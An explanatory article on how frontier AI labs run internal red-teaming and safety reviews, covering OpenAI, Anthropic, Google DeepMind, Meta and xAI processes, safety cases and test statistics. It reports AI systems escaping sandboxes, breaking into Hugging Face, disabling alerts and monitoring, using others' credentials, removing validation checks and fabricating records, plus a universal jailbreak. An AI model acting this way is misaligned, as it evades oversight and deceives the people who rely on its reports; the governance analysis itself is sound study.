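# Internal red-teaming and safety review in frontier AI labs

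## What internal safety review is

Internal safety review is the process in which an AI company's staff assess a model's risks and advise on whether and how to go ahead with it. It matters most at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Reviewers test a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, check the safeguards meant to contain both, and report to the company's leaders. The public usually hears about the process at a launch, when a lab decides whether to deploy the model fully, deploy it with restrictions, delay it or withhold it.

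Outsiders do some of this work, but the companies that build the models do much of the testing internally, as Kumari observes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The public therefore learns about the process largely from the labs' own policies, which incidents and press reports can only partly check.

Two terms recur in those policies. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk of a model in use, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers, monitoring its users or limiting who gets access. A capability threshold is a preset level of dangerous ability at which the lab has committed to stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help people with only basic technical training to create a known threat. It can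 reach "Critical" by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine.

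### What a lab decides at each stage

A lab makes safety decisions about the same model at several stages. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI distinguishes three: research, when it trains and tests the model inside sandboxes (closed computing environments with restricted permissions); internal deployment, when employees use the model for practical work; and external deployment, when it reaches customers and the public. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. The company's first framework, from December 2023, already set different standards for different stages. According to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), OpenAI would deploy a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was rated "medium" or below, but could continue developing one rated "high".

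At the research stage, the lab decides whether to start a training run, whether to continue it, and what barriers to put around it. One reason to review this early, given in 2023 UK government guidance, is that new capabilities and risks can appear while a model is still in development. On September 20, 2026, for example, a research model in training at OpenAI used a gap in its sandbox's network restrictions to reach an outside chatbot. A monitoring system caught the behaviour and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, as NDTV reports in *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The company now requires an approved safety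 case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, as Raj (2026) describes in *Stopped in 35 secs*.

When OpenAI's employees use a model internally, they can give it access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, IT之家 notes, so the lab relies less on isolating the model and more on monitoring and the model's own conduct. Labs also have a strong motive to start internal use early, because a capable model can speed up the research that produces the next one. OpenAI's framework partly covers this stage. It requires a model at the High threshold in cybersecurity to have safeguards against misalignment, in which the model acts against its developers' intentions, before large-scale internal deployment. In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work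 on its then unreleased model Astra until that work met stricter security controls, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research aimed at making the next generation more capable, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

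When a lab releases a model externally, some users will try to misuse it, and they will have more time and ingenuity than any test team. The lab can restrict or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo what users have already done with it.

Companies' commitments at these stages are uneven. METR found that nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development, but only six did both. (Anthropic, one of the six, has since rewritten its policy.) OpenAI's language became firmer during 2026. In May, its *Frontier Governance Framework* said that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle"; by November, the company was describing a review that a model must pass to advance. Later that month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a law requiring frontier companies to assess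 alignment, monitoring and security whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as at release, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

### Who does what

Internal safety review involves four jobs, although people often speak of a lab's "safety team" as if one group did them all. A claim that "safety approved the model" means little until the reader knows which job it refers to.

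The people who build a model choose its data, run its training and fix its faults. They know the model better than anyone else in the company, and they want it to succeed.

The red team consists of people, or AI systems they direct, who attack or probe the model to find failures before others do. It reports its findings, and others decide how to respond. A serious failure may be easy to fix, and a lab may reasonably accept a minor one. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that an organisation need not address every risk its red team identifies, though it benefits from knowing them all.

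Advisers judge the evidence, and at OpenAI they are a group of leaders from across the company. OpenAI's framework gives them considerable discretion. To judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, they consider its test scores along with broader factors, including how sound the tests were. After reviewing the safeguards, they can recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend stronger ones or different conditions of release.

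The company's leaders then decide. OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee, "can approve or reject" its advisers' recommendations. A decision to proceed against the reviewers' recommendation is an override. An override would not in itself breach OpenAI's framework, which gives leaders that power. A record without overrides does not prove that leaders have always deferred to their advisers, because advisers who know what the leadership wants may soften a recommendation before writing it down, so that no override is needed.

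### From war games to language models

Majumdar and colleagues trace the "red" in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a board game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces represented Prussia's forces and red pieces the enemy's. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red side played the Soviet Union.

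Intelligence failures led to a second meaning of "red team". After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in 1973, Israeli intelligence set up a unit called *Ipcha Mistabra*, "the opposite side", to argue against prevailing assumptions. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US military established formal red teams, and a school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to question a plan's premises and work out alternatives. This kind of red team challenges beliefs, and can do so before anyone has built or launched anything.

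In computer security, "red teaming" stayed closer to its older meaning. The US National Security Agency used red teams in the 1980s to assess classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of specialists to find holes in their defences. These teams had the fairly definite job of breaking into a particular network or building as a real attacker would.

In AI the term became looser. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports from a workshop of practitioners that many people use "red team" to mean a group of testers who try to make a model produce unwanted outputs. Others use the term for capability elicitation, which means finding out what a model can do, and some deny that red-teaming has to be adversarial. Majumdar and colleagues complain that most AI red teams look for flaws in a single finished model, whereas the military exercise examined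 a whole plan before approval. This criticism fits the labs less well than it did. OpenAI, for instance, has teams of its strongest models continuously trying to escape its research sandboxes, which tests the company's containment as much as any model. Still, red teams are rarely responsible for judging whether the lab should pursue the plan at all, a question that falls to the advisers if anyone in the company takes it up.

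### Incomplete knowledge and the cost of delay

Reviewers never know as much about a model as they would like, because training produces abilities that nobody specified and tests uncover them piecemeal. OpenAI treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. CSET points out that attack tests can prove that a weakness exists but cannot prove that there are none. Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper, summarised by Kumari, that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

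More time would reduce this ignorance, but delaying a release can hurt a company. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude, its main model, for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety, and that this had "real commercial consequences". ChatGPT came out in the meantime. In February 2025, shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that people might use the model to create biological weapons. The company was then closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Amodei ordered further tests, which took almost a week and showed that the model was less powerful than the team had feared. He later called the delay painful, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg.

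Competition can also shorten testing. OpenAI's testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with the later model o3, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times, cited in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. By November 2026, the company was saying that its new requirements slowed its releases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warned of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives.

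It is harder to establish how much labs give up for safety. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model (the long first phase of training) by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its security and the model's alignment. A sceptical blogger objects in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original date and the delay. The blogger concedes that some delay probably occurred, because Anthropic had disclosed one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

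A reviewer who asks for another month is at a disadvantage in such a company, because someone in finance can estimate what the month will cost, while the harm it might prevent is usually a guess. A lab under that strain may reduce the review to a token one, which staff carry out but which could not have changed the decision. Majumdar and colleagues warn of a related failing, in which red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" if the organisation has no process for turning findings into improvements. A review can end in approval without being token. According to Bloomberg, the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet waited for the results of its week of tests.

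### One model through the stages

Suppose a lab plans to build a model called Heron. Before training, the builders submit a plan and a forecast that Heron may reach the lab's capability threshold for cyberattacks. The advisers recommend going ahead on condition that the training system has no internet connection, and the leaders agree. Partway through training, staff test a checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) and find Heron ahead of the forecast, so the leaders tighten security before they let the run continue. When training ends, the lab's engineers want to use Heron for their own programming. The red team finds that when Heron cannot finish a task, it sometimes searches for passwords that nobody gave it. On the advisers' recommendation, the leaders allow a small group to use Heron internally, with monitoring. Before external release, the red team plays outside attackers and gets past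 Heron's refusals in a long conversation. The builders add a filter, and three days later the red team gets past that too. The advisers recommend releasing Heron only to customers the lab has vetted until the filter withstands attack. The leaders must now decide, with a rival about to launch. If they accept the advice, Heron is released with restrictions. If they release it to everyone, that is an override. If they had settled on a full release before the red team began, and would have gone through with it whatever the tests found, the last round was a token review. After the launch, the lab continues to monitor Heron, and a failure that its testers missed can send the model back to the advisers.

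## How a release decision passes through the review bodies

OpenAI has described its release process in enough detail for an outsider to follow. The teams that test a model report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is made up of the company's advisers. The leadership decides whether to follow the group's recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whose members sit on the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, oversees that decision and can halt a release.

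OpenAI set out most of these steps in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. It has since published two documents that overlap with the framework. The first is the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, written to meet new laws in California and the European Union, and the second is a November 2026 description of its reviews at each stage of a model's life. Both leave the company more room to decide when to involve the SAG.

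### Which models need a review

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability under the Preparedness Framework: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. To be tracked, an ability must offer a plausible, measurable route to severe harm that was not available with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. A SAG recommendation to deploy a model therefore covers only some of the harms the model might cause.

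OpenAI requires a review of a deployment if the model could plausibly reach a capability threshold and no earlier report on safeguards covers the resulting risks. This includes every frontier model it plans to release, and any agent that substantially advances the state of the art, even if only employees will use it. A change to an existing model can also require a new review, such as when OpenAI lets customers retrain it or publishes its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone could then copy). Models derived from one that fell short of the High threshold generally need no extra measures, unless OpenAI has reason to suspect a large gain in ability.

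When it is unclear whether the framework applies, the SAG decides. This is one of the few questions the group settles itself. If it treats a new model as a minor update, nobody has to write the reports that the rest of the review relies on.

### From test results to a recommendation

Testers begin with automated tests, which OpenAI runs on every covered model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance. Reaching it suggests that the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. To estimate what a determined attacker could extract, the testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, with its most capable settings and the best available supporting software, rather than the setup customers will get. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in a Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that affects how to interpret them.

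The SAG can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming, a laboratory study or an evaluation by outsiders. A high score does not oblige the group to find that the model has crossed the threshold. But OpenAI reports in its Frontier Governance Framework that, as a precaution, it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it, even without direct evidence.

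If a model is over a threshold, staff also compile a Safeguards Report. They list the ways severe harm could occur, match each to the safeguards against it, present evidence that those safeguards work, and estimate the remaining risk. They should also disclose any notable limits of the evidence.

The SAG weighs the two reports together. It also considers what other companies have already released, since releasing a model with a dangerous ability adds less risk when that ability is already widely available. A lab could use this reasoning to weaken its safeguards to match its least careful competitor, so OpenAI has attached conditions. Before relaxing its safeguards on these grounds, the company must confirm that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, judge that the change will not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly.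 It must also remain more protective than the competitor.

The SAG can then recommend deployment, further tests, or stronger safeguards or conditions, and it is supposed to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI's list of options does not include simply recommending against release. The SAG could presumably tell the leadership if it believed no safeguard would be enough, but the procedure is written as if every objection will come with a remedy.

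For example, the Capabilities Report for Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, would record that the model had reached the threshold for cyberattacks. Its Safeguards Report would have to disclose that the red team got past the new filter within three days. The advisers' proposal to release Heron only to vetted customers would count as a different condition of deployment and would go to the leadership as a recommendation.

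### What the leadership can do with the advice

"Leadership" in the framework means the chief executive or a person he designates. That person decides whether to deploy and can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards. OpenAI notes that the SAG cannot "filibuster" a decision by withholding or delaying its advice, and that the leadership can decide without it. In an emergency, the company can ask the SAG to fast-track a report while the SAG's chair coordinates an immediate response with the leadership.

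The leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which the leadership can renew. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the SAG does not have to reach a majority. Formally, the SAG advises an executive who chose its members and can disregard their advice, though whether they can advise freely is a separate question.

An override should still leave an internal record. OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the SAG and the group's decision and reasoning. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information, and may report a suspected breach of the framework. For major deployments, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for deploying, but not the SAG's recommendation, so readers of those disclosures may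 be unable to tell whether the leadership followed it.

### What the board committee can halt

OpenAI announced the SSC in May 2024, after disbanding its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling existential dangers from AI. That September, Quartz listed four members: Zico Kolter, the chair, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. Kolter still chaired the committee in 2026, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reportedly joined it in September of that year.

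In its early work, the committee spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety and security processes and then made recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI's *update on safety and security practices*. It also examined the safety test results for OpenAI's o1 model and the criteria the company had used to judge whether the model was fit to launch.

Under the Preparedness Framework, the SSC can review the leadership's decisions and demand reports, while the board can reverse a decision or impose a different one. The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated social purpose alongside profit. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for nonprofit control of OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained terms that let the SSC require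 measures to reduce risk, up to and including halting a model's release. Under the same terms, the corporation's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security.

Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the SSC had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said that its requests for more data before a final review had held up a model on many other occasions, and that the committee had met no resistance. Testimony in court is better evidence than a company's description of its own procedures, but Kolter chairs the committee, and the public does not know which models were involved or what worried the committee.

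The committee's reach is also uncertain, because OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security" ones. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, made up of part-time board members, has its own staff to help it oversee the company. As of September 2026, Kolter was still the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the corporation's board.

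A committee that meets periodically and depends on management for information is badly placed to catch staff's day-to-day decisions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On June 27, OpenAI staff had linked the agents' suspicious activity to the test, but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, staff repaired it, and tests resumed on July 7. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier escapes. The committee later oversaw the investigation.

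### How OpenAI's process changed in 2026

The Frontier Governance Framework, much like the Preparedness Framework, bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. OpenAI must also write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that judgement, which gives later reviewers a definite record to check. The SAG's role is less definite, since its recommendations and those of outside experts inform the written justification "as available and appropriate". In the European Union, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the risks.

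Not For Private Gain calls the new document a watered-down version of the old one. The coalition points out that the new document does not commit OpenAI to stop development at the Critical threshold, does not make the SAG responsible for deciding whether safeguards suffice, and mostly concerns models released outside the company. It also objects that OpenAI now only "may" seek outside views, where it had earlier promised to work with third parties. But the earlier promise applied only when OpenAI thought outside testing was warranted and feasible, so this change is smaller than it looks.

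When OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework, it described the Preparedness Framework as the continuing "foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. If so, the company has two sets of commitments, and the stricter set is largely voluntary. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the Frontier Governance Framework, which gives the company a reason to promise less in it.

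On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity. For a model at that level, the older framework, version 2, requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but it had not done so.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also kept its largest planned run on hold. Some Astra training and testing continued under the new security standards, but a significant number of other jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to safer systems. OpenAI restarted the large run on August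 28 and later gave Astra a restricted release.

Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising safeguards it should have settled in advance. OpenAI could reply that version 2 required it to specify safeguards, not to publish them in a revised framework first, and that it did slow down. The objection still has force, because OpenAI worked out the standard for Astra while the model was waiting. Thresholds are set early so that reviewers know what they will demand before a finished model and the money spent on it start to influence them.

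On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The April 2025 text was still in force in September, but by then it no longer matched OpenAI's corporate structure or the SSC's new powers. In mid-November, Kumari still described a framework that combines automated tests with deeper expert assessments, as version 2 does. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published a replacement since.

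Later that month, OpenAI wrote in its account of the stage-by-stage reviews that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. But under version 2, the SAG receives the reports on every covered deployment.

The word "may" could be innocent, since OpenAI now reviews far more than releases and a committee of senior leaders could not examine every research job. But it would also allow staff to settle a difficult case among themselves. Either way, outsiders can no longer assume that the SAG took part when OpenAI states that a model has passed its safety review.

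### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's equivalent of the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI acknowledges that its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Under the versions of Anthropic's policy in force during 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision jointly. The decision therefore needed a second person's approval, although both people were part of management. Before going ahead, they informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

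Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 relies on regular risk reports, in which the company assesses its models' dangers and its measures against them. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and no longer promises to stop if it has no significant lead over its competitors. Its leaders can still choose to wait, as they did when they postponed pretraining by six weeks. Anthropic said the choice was independent of any security incidents, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom. A voluntary delay like this shows some willingness to accept setbacks, but it doesn't create a rule that internal reviewers could invoke the next time.

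Google DeepMind's review bodies have an approval power that the SAG lacks. The company's Frontier Safety Framework, as it stood in 2025, calls for a safety case when a model reaches a "critical capability level", Google's term for a capability threshold. The model can't be generally released until a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. The February 2025 version named three councils that might approve the company's response to a dangerous capability: two within Google DeepMind, one for AGI safety and one for responsibility and safety, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Kumari reports that the evidence comes from automated tests and from specialist teams that attack the models by hand.

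Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework gives the decision to a leadership team. Research and product teams first assess the risk that remains after safeguards, with help from reviewers in other disciplines where needed. The leaders can then approve the release, ask for more tests or require stronger safeguards. xAI's 2025 risk management framework instead assigns "risk owners", individuals responsible for particular dangers. This makes it easier to identify who is to blame for a neglected risk, but does less to establish who could stop a launch.

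Researchers have begun to compare these documents systematically. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria are adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover four areas, including governance. Such comparisons can show that a company has promised too little, but not whether it kept its promises.

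### The safety case as a document for reviewers

The safety case also comes from older industries where failures kill people, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case covers only a stated use, because an argument that is sound for a hundred supervised employees may fail for the general public. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to development as well as deployment, and notes that they can inform decisions about internal use.

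A test report gives reviewers the test results. In a safety case, the developer must also explain why those results justify releasing the model. The developer starts with a claim, such as that criminals will not use the model to carry out a major cyberattack, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. Reviewers can then see which part of the argument a new finding weakens.

OpenAI's Safeguards Reports already partly follow this structure. OpenAI suggests several claims that could support deploying a model despite the risk of misuse: the model resists attempts to extract harmful help, monitors catch abusers before they do too much damage, or the company admits only users it has good reason to trust. Staff can test the first claim by measuring how much effort a red team needs to extract harmful help, and the second by measuring how reliably and quickly the monitors detect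 abuse.

Because the red team got past Heron's filter, the lab could no longer claim that the filter resists attack. A case for wide release would then have to rely on monitoring, which may be too slow to stop a fast cyberattack. A case for release to vetted customers could instead rely on trust in those customers, and reviewers would examine how well the lab checks their identities.

The case must also address the risk that the model causes harm on its own initiative. The developer might argue that the model cannot carry out long tasks alone, that it reliably follows instructions, or that its sandbox and monitors would contain it. As the model gains wider access, the case depends less on containment and more on alignment.

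In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company asks developers to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers should check the training data for tasks that reward cheating, attack their own sandboxes using partly trained models, and keep tamper-proof records of the agents' actions. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level of recognition that would block the run. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

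According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior executives should review each safety case, including a head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them should be able to veto the training run. The executives in charge of the run should be accountable for the safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews, so that the training teams have their own incentive to do the safety work.

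On paper, OpenAI's head of safety would be able to stop a training run with a single objection, whereas even unanimous advice from the SAG cannot stop a release if the chief executive wants to proceed. It is not clear whether the chief executive could also overrule a veto on training.

OpenAI has built some of these decisions into its computer systems. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains that before a model in a research job produces any output, the software running it must get permission from a central service called Control Room. If someone has stopped the job, Control Room denies permission and the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. A second model that monitors the training can also trigger a stop. If Control Room fails, the jobs it controls stop too. At least in frontier research, staff can now halt a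 team's work without its cooperation.

The written rules have gaps, and people still have to react to warnings in time. OpenAI recommends that a run pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert before a deadline, IT之家 reports. In the September 20 incident, a reviewer acknowledged the alert, so this rule alone would not have stopped the run. OpenAI had already given its teams a stricter rule in August, telling them to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, according to Help Net Security. If that rule covered the September run, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

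A safety case has weaknesses that no procedure will remove. The people who write it usually want the project to go ahead, and their argument can be persuasive even if it misses a danger they failed to imagine. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that it will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. The main benefit for reviewers may be modest, in that the developer has to write down its assumptions and critics can then challenge them.

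OpenAI now wants its competitors to accept a similar burden. At the end of November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed level of ability. The review at the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

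### Who holds which power

The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI follow their 2025 frameworks. The signatories for Anthropic are those named in its 2025 policy.

| Decision | Who tests | Who advises | Who decides | Who can stop it | What is undisclosed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: release | Internal teams, sometimes with outside evaluators | SAG | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive; SSC; full board | What the SAG recommended; which models the SSC delayed, and why |
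| OpenAI: reinforcement-learning run | Training and safety teams | Authors of the safety case | Several senior executives | Any of those executives; staff or a monitoring model, once the run has begun | Whether the chief executive can overrule a veto |
| Anthropic: release | Internal teams, sometimes with outside evaluators | Internal and outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two executives | How often they have gone against staff advice |
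| Google DeepMind: release | Automated tests and specialist red teams | Authors of the safety case | A corporate governance body | The same body, by withholding approval | Which body ruled on a particular model |
| Meta: release | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several disciplines, as needed | A leadership team | The same team | Who sits on the team |
| xAI: release | Internal teams | Risk owners | Unclear | Unclear | Whether a risk owner can block a launch |

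## How internal red teams produce evidence

Advisers and executives judge a model largely by what its testers report. Testers start to shape their findings before they send the first prompt, by choosing which version of the model to attack and how long to keep trying. Outside evaluators face the same choices as a lab's own staff and have published some of the fullest accounts of these choices.

### Setting up an exercise

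A red team starts with a threat model, which describes the system, the people who might use or attack it, and the harm that could follow. CSET gives the example of an office assistant that can read and send a company's email. A team worried about data theft might hide instructions in an incoming message and see whether the assistant forwards private files. The team would learn little from that test about whether the assistant might damage the company's systems during ordinary work, with no attacker involved.

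A realistic threat model also limits what the imagined attacker can do. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking how much computing power attackers have and how often they can query the model. An attack that needs thousands of undisguised attempts is less of a threat to a company that bans suspicious users. But anyone who has a model's weights can usually break its safeguards with a little retraining.

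Next, the team agrees on what counts as a failure. This is difficult in cybersecurity, where the same tool can protect a network or break into one. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (2026), Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli of Scale AI, which sells red-teaming, advise testers to score the user's request separately from the model's response, and to count refusing a legitimate request as a failure too. On their 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts, the leading open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) produced a violation 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time.

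Testers' knowledge limits what they will find. Majumdar and colleagues note that employees who serve as red-teamers often know little about law, ethics or other cultures, and that most testing is in English. A lab can hire specialists to fill some of the gaps it knows about.

Testers also need suitable access to the model. CSET suggests attacking it both with and without its safeguards, to measure how much they contribute. OpenAI has given outside biology and cybersecurity testers both versions, and has let some organisations read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. Wang and colleagues also suggest testing each safeguard separately, because a strong one can hide the failures of a weak one. Separate tests also show whether two filters miss the same attacks, in which case the second adds little.

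A long exercise can produce more responses than people can read, so testers often use another AI model to score them. In CSET's survey of 18 tools for running such tests, more than half offered AI scoring and none explicitly provided for human scoring. CSET found nothing in the tools' documentation about how reliable the AI scores are.

At the end, the team can hand over a full log of prompts and responses, a summary figure such as the share of attacks that succeeded, or both. The summary is easier to compare across models, but it doesn't show how serious the successful attacks were. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks evaluators to report the claim they were testing, the exact model and safeguards, the time and computing power they used, and their checks for misleading results. A lab's advisers need the same details from its internal red team.

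### Abilities, safeguards and unwanted behaviour

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try hard to draw out its abilities. If Heron breaks into a practice network, the lab knows Heron can do so, at least under the test's conditions. If Heron fails, it may lack the ability or have needed better tools. It may also have refused the task, in which case the testers learn something about its safeguards but very little about its skill.

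When testers attack a model's safeguards, they assume the model can do harm and check whether a user can get it to. The UK government's AI Security Institute did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got the model to give forbidden cybersecurity help on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to build software that reapplied the method throughout a long session. OpenAI concludes that a lab cannot claim its safeguards resist experts if it has tested them only with simple prompts.

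Some safeguards also have to work against the model itself. Kumari reports that OpenAI has tested its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable the monitoring.

Testers can also look for harmful things a model does without anyone asking, such as Heron's searches for passwords. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran tests of this kind on each other's public models, and Anthropic concentrated on the most concerning actions the models might take. Searching for such actions can prove that a model will misbehave in some situation, but provides little evidence of how often it will do so in ordinary use. The cause of misbehavior may be mundane. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), an agent at OpenAI disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send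 Slack messages as covering the alerts.

Reviewers can go wrong by using a test result to answer a question the test didn't cover. Tests for unprompted misbehavior, such as taking passwords to finish an honest task, don't show whether a model would help a criminal who asks cleverly, and the reverse is also true.

### Human and automated testers

Automation is most useful for repeating known tests. OpenAI runs fixed sets of tasks on successive models to compare them and to catch old faults that return. It also has AI agents use large amounts of computing power to search for new failures. Infobae reports that these auditing agents found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records without telling the user. According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI cautions that such findings depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources,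 and do not show how common the problems are in real use.

CSET doubts that AI testers are creative enough to replace people, though its survey predates OpenAI's latest auditing agents. Human and automated testing also complement each other. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, holds public competitions in which people attack them, then uses the attacks in the benchmarks behind its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Once a person has invented an attack, software can try it on every new model.

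### What a clean result proves

Suppose a red team runs 3,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the model fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. To find the highest failure rate that the testers cannot rule out with 95% confidence, they set that chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%

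At ten million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures daily. That figure is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the team would need about 30 million trials without a failure. Whether that is necessary depends on the type of failure, since a company might tolerate 10,000 rude answers a day but not one usable recipe for a biological weapon.

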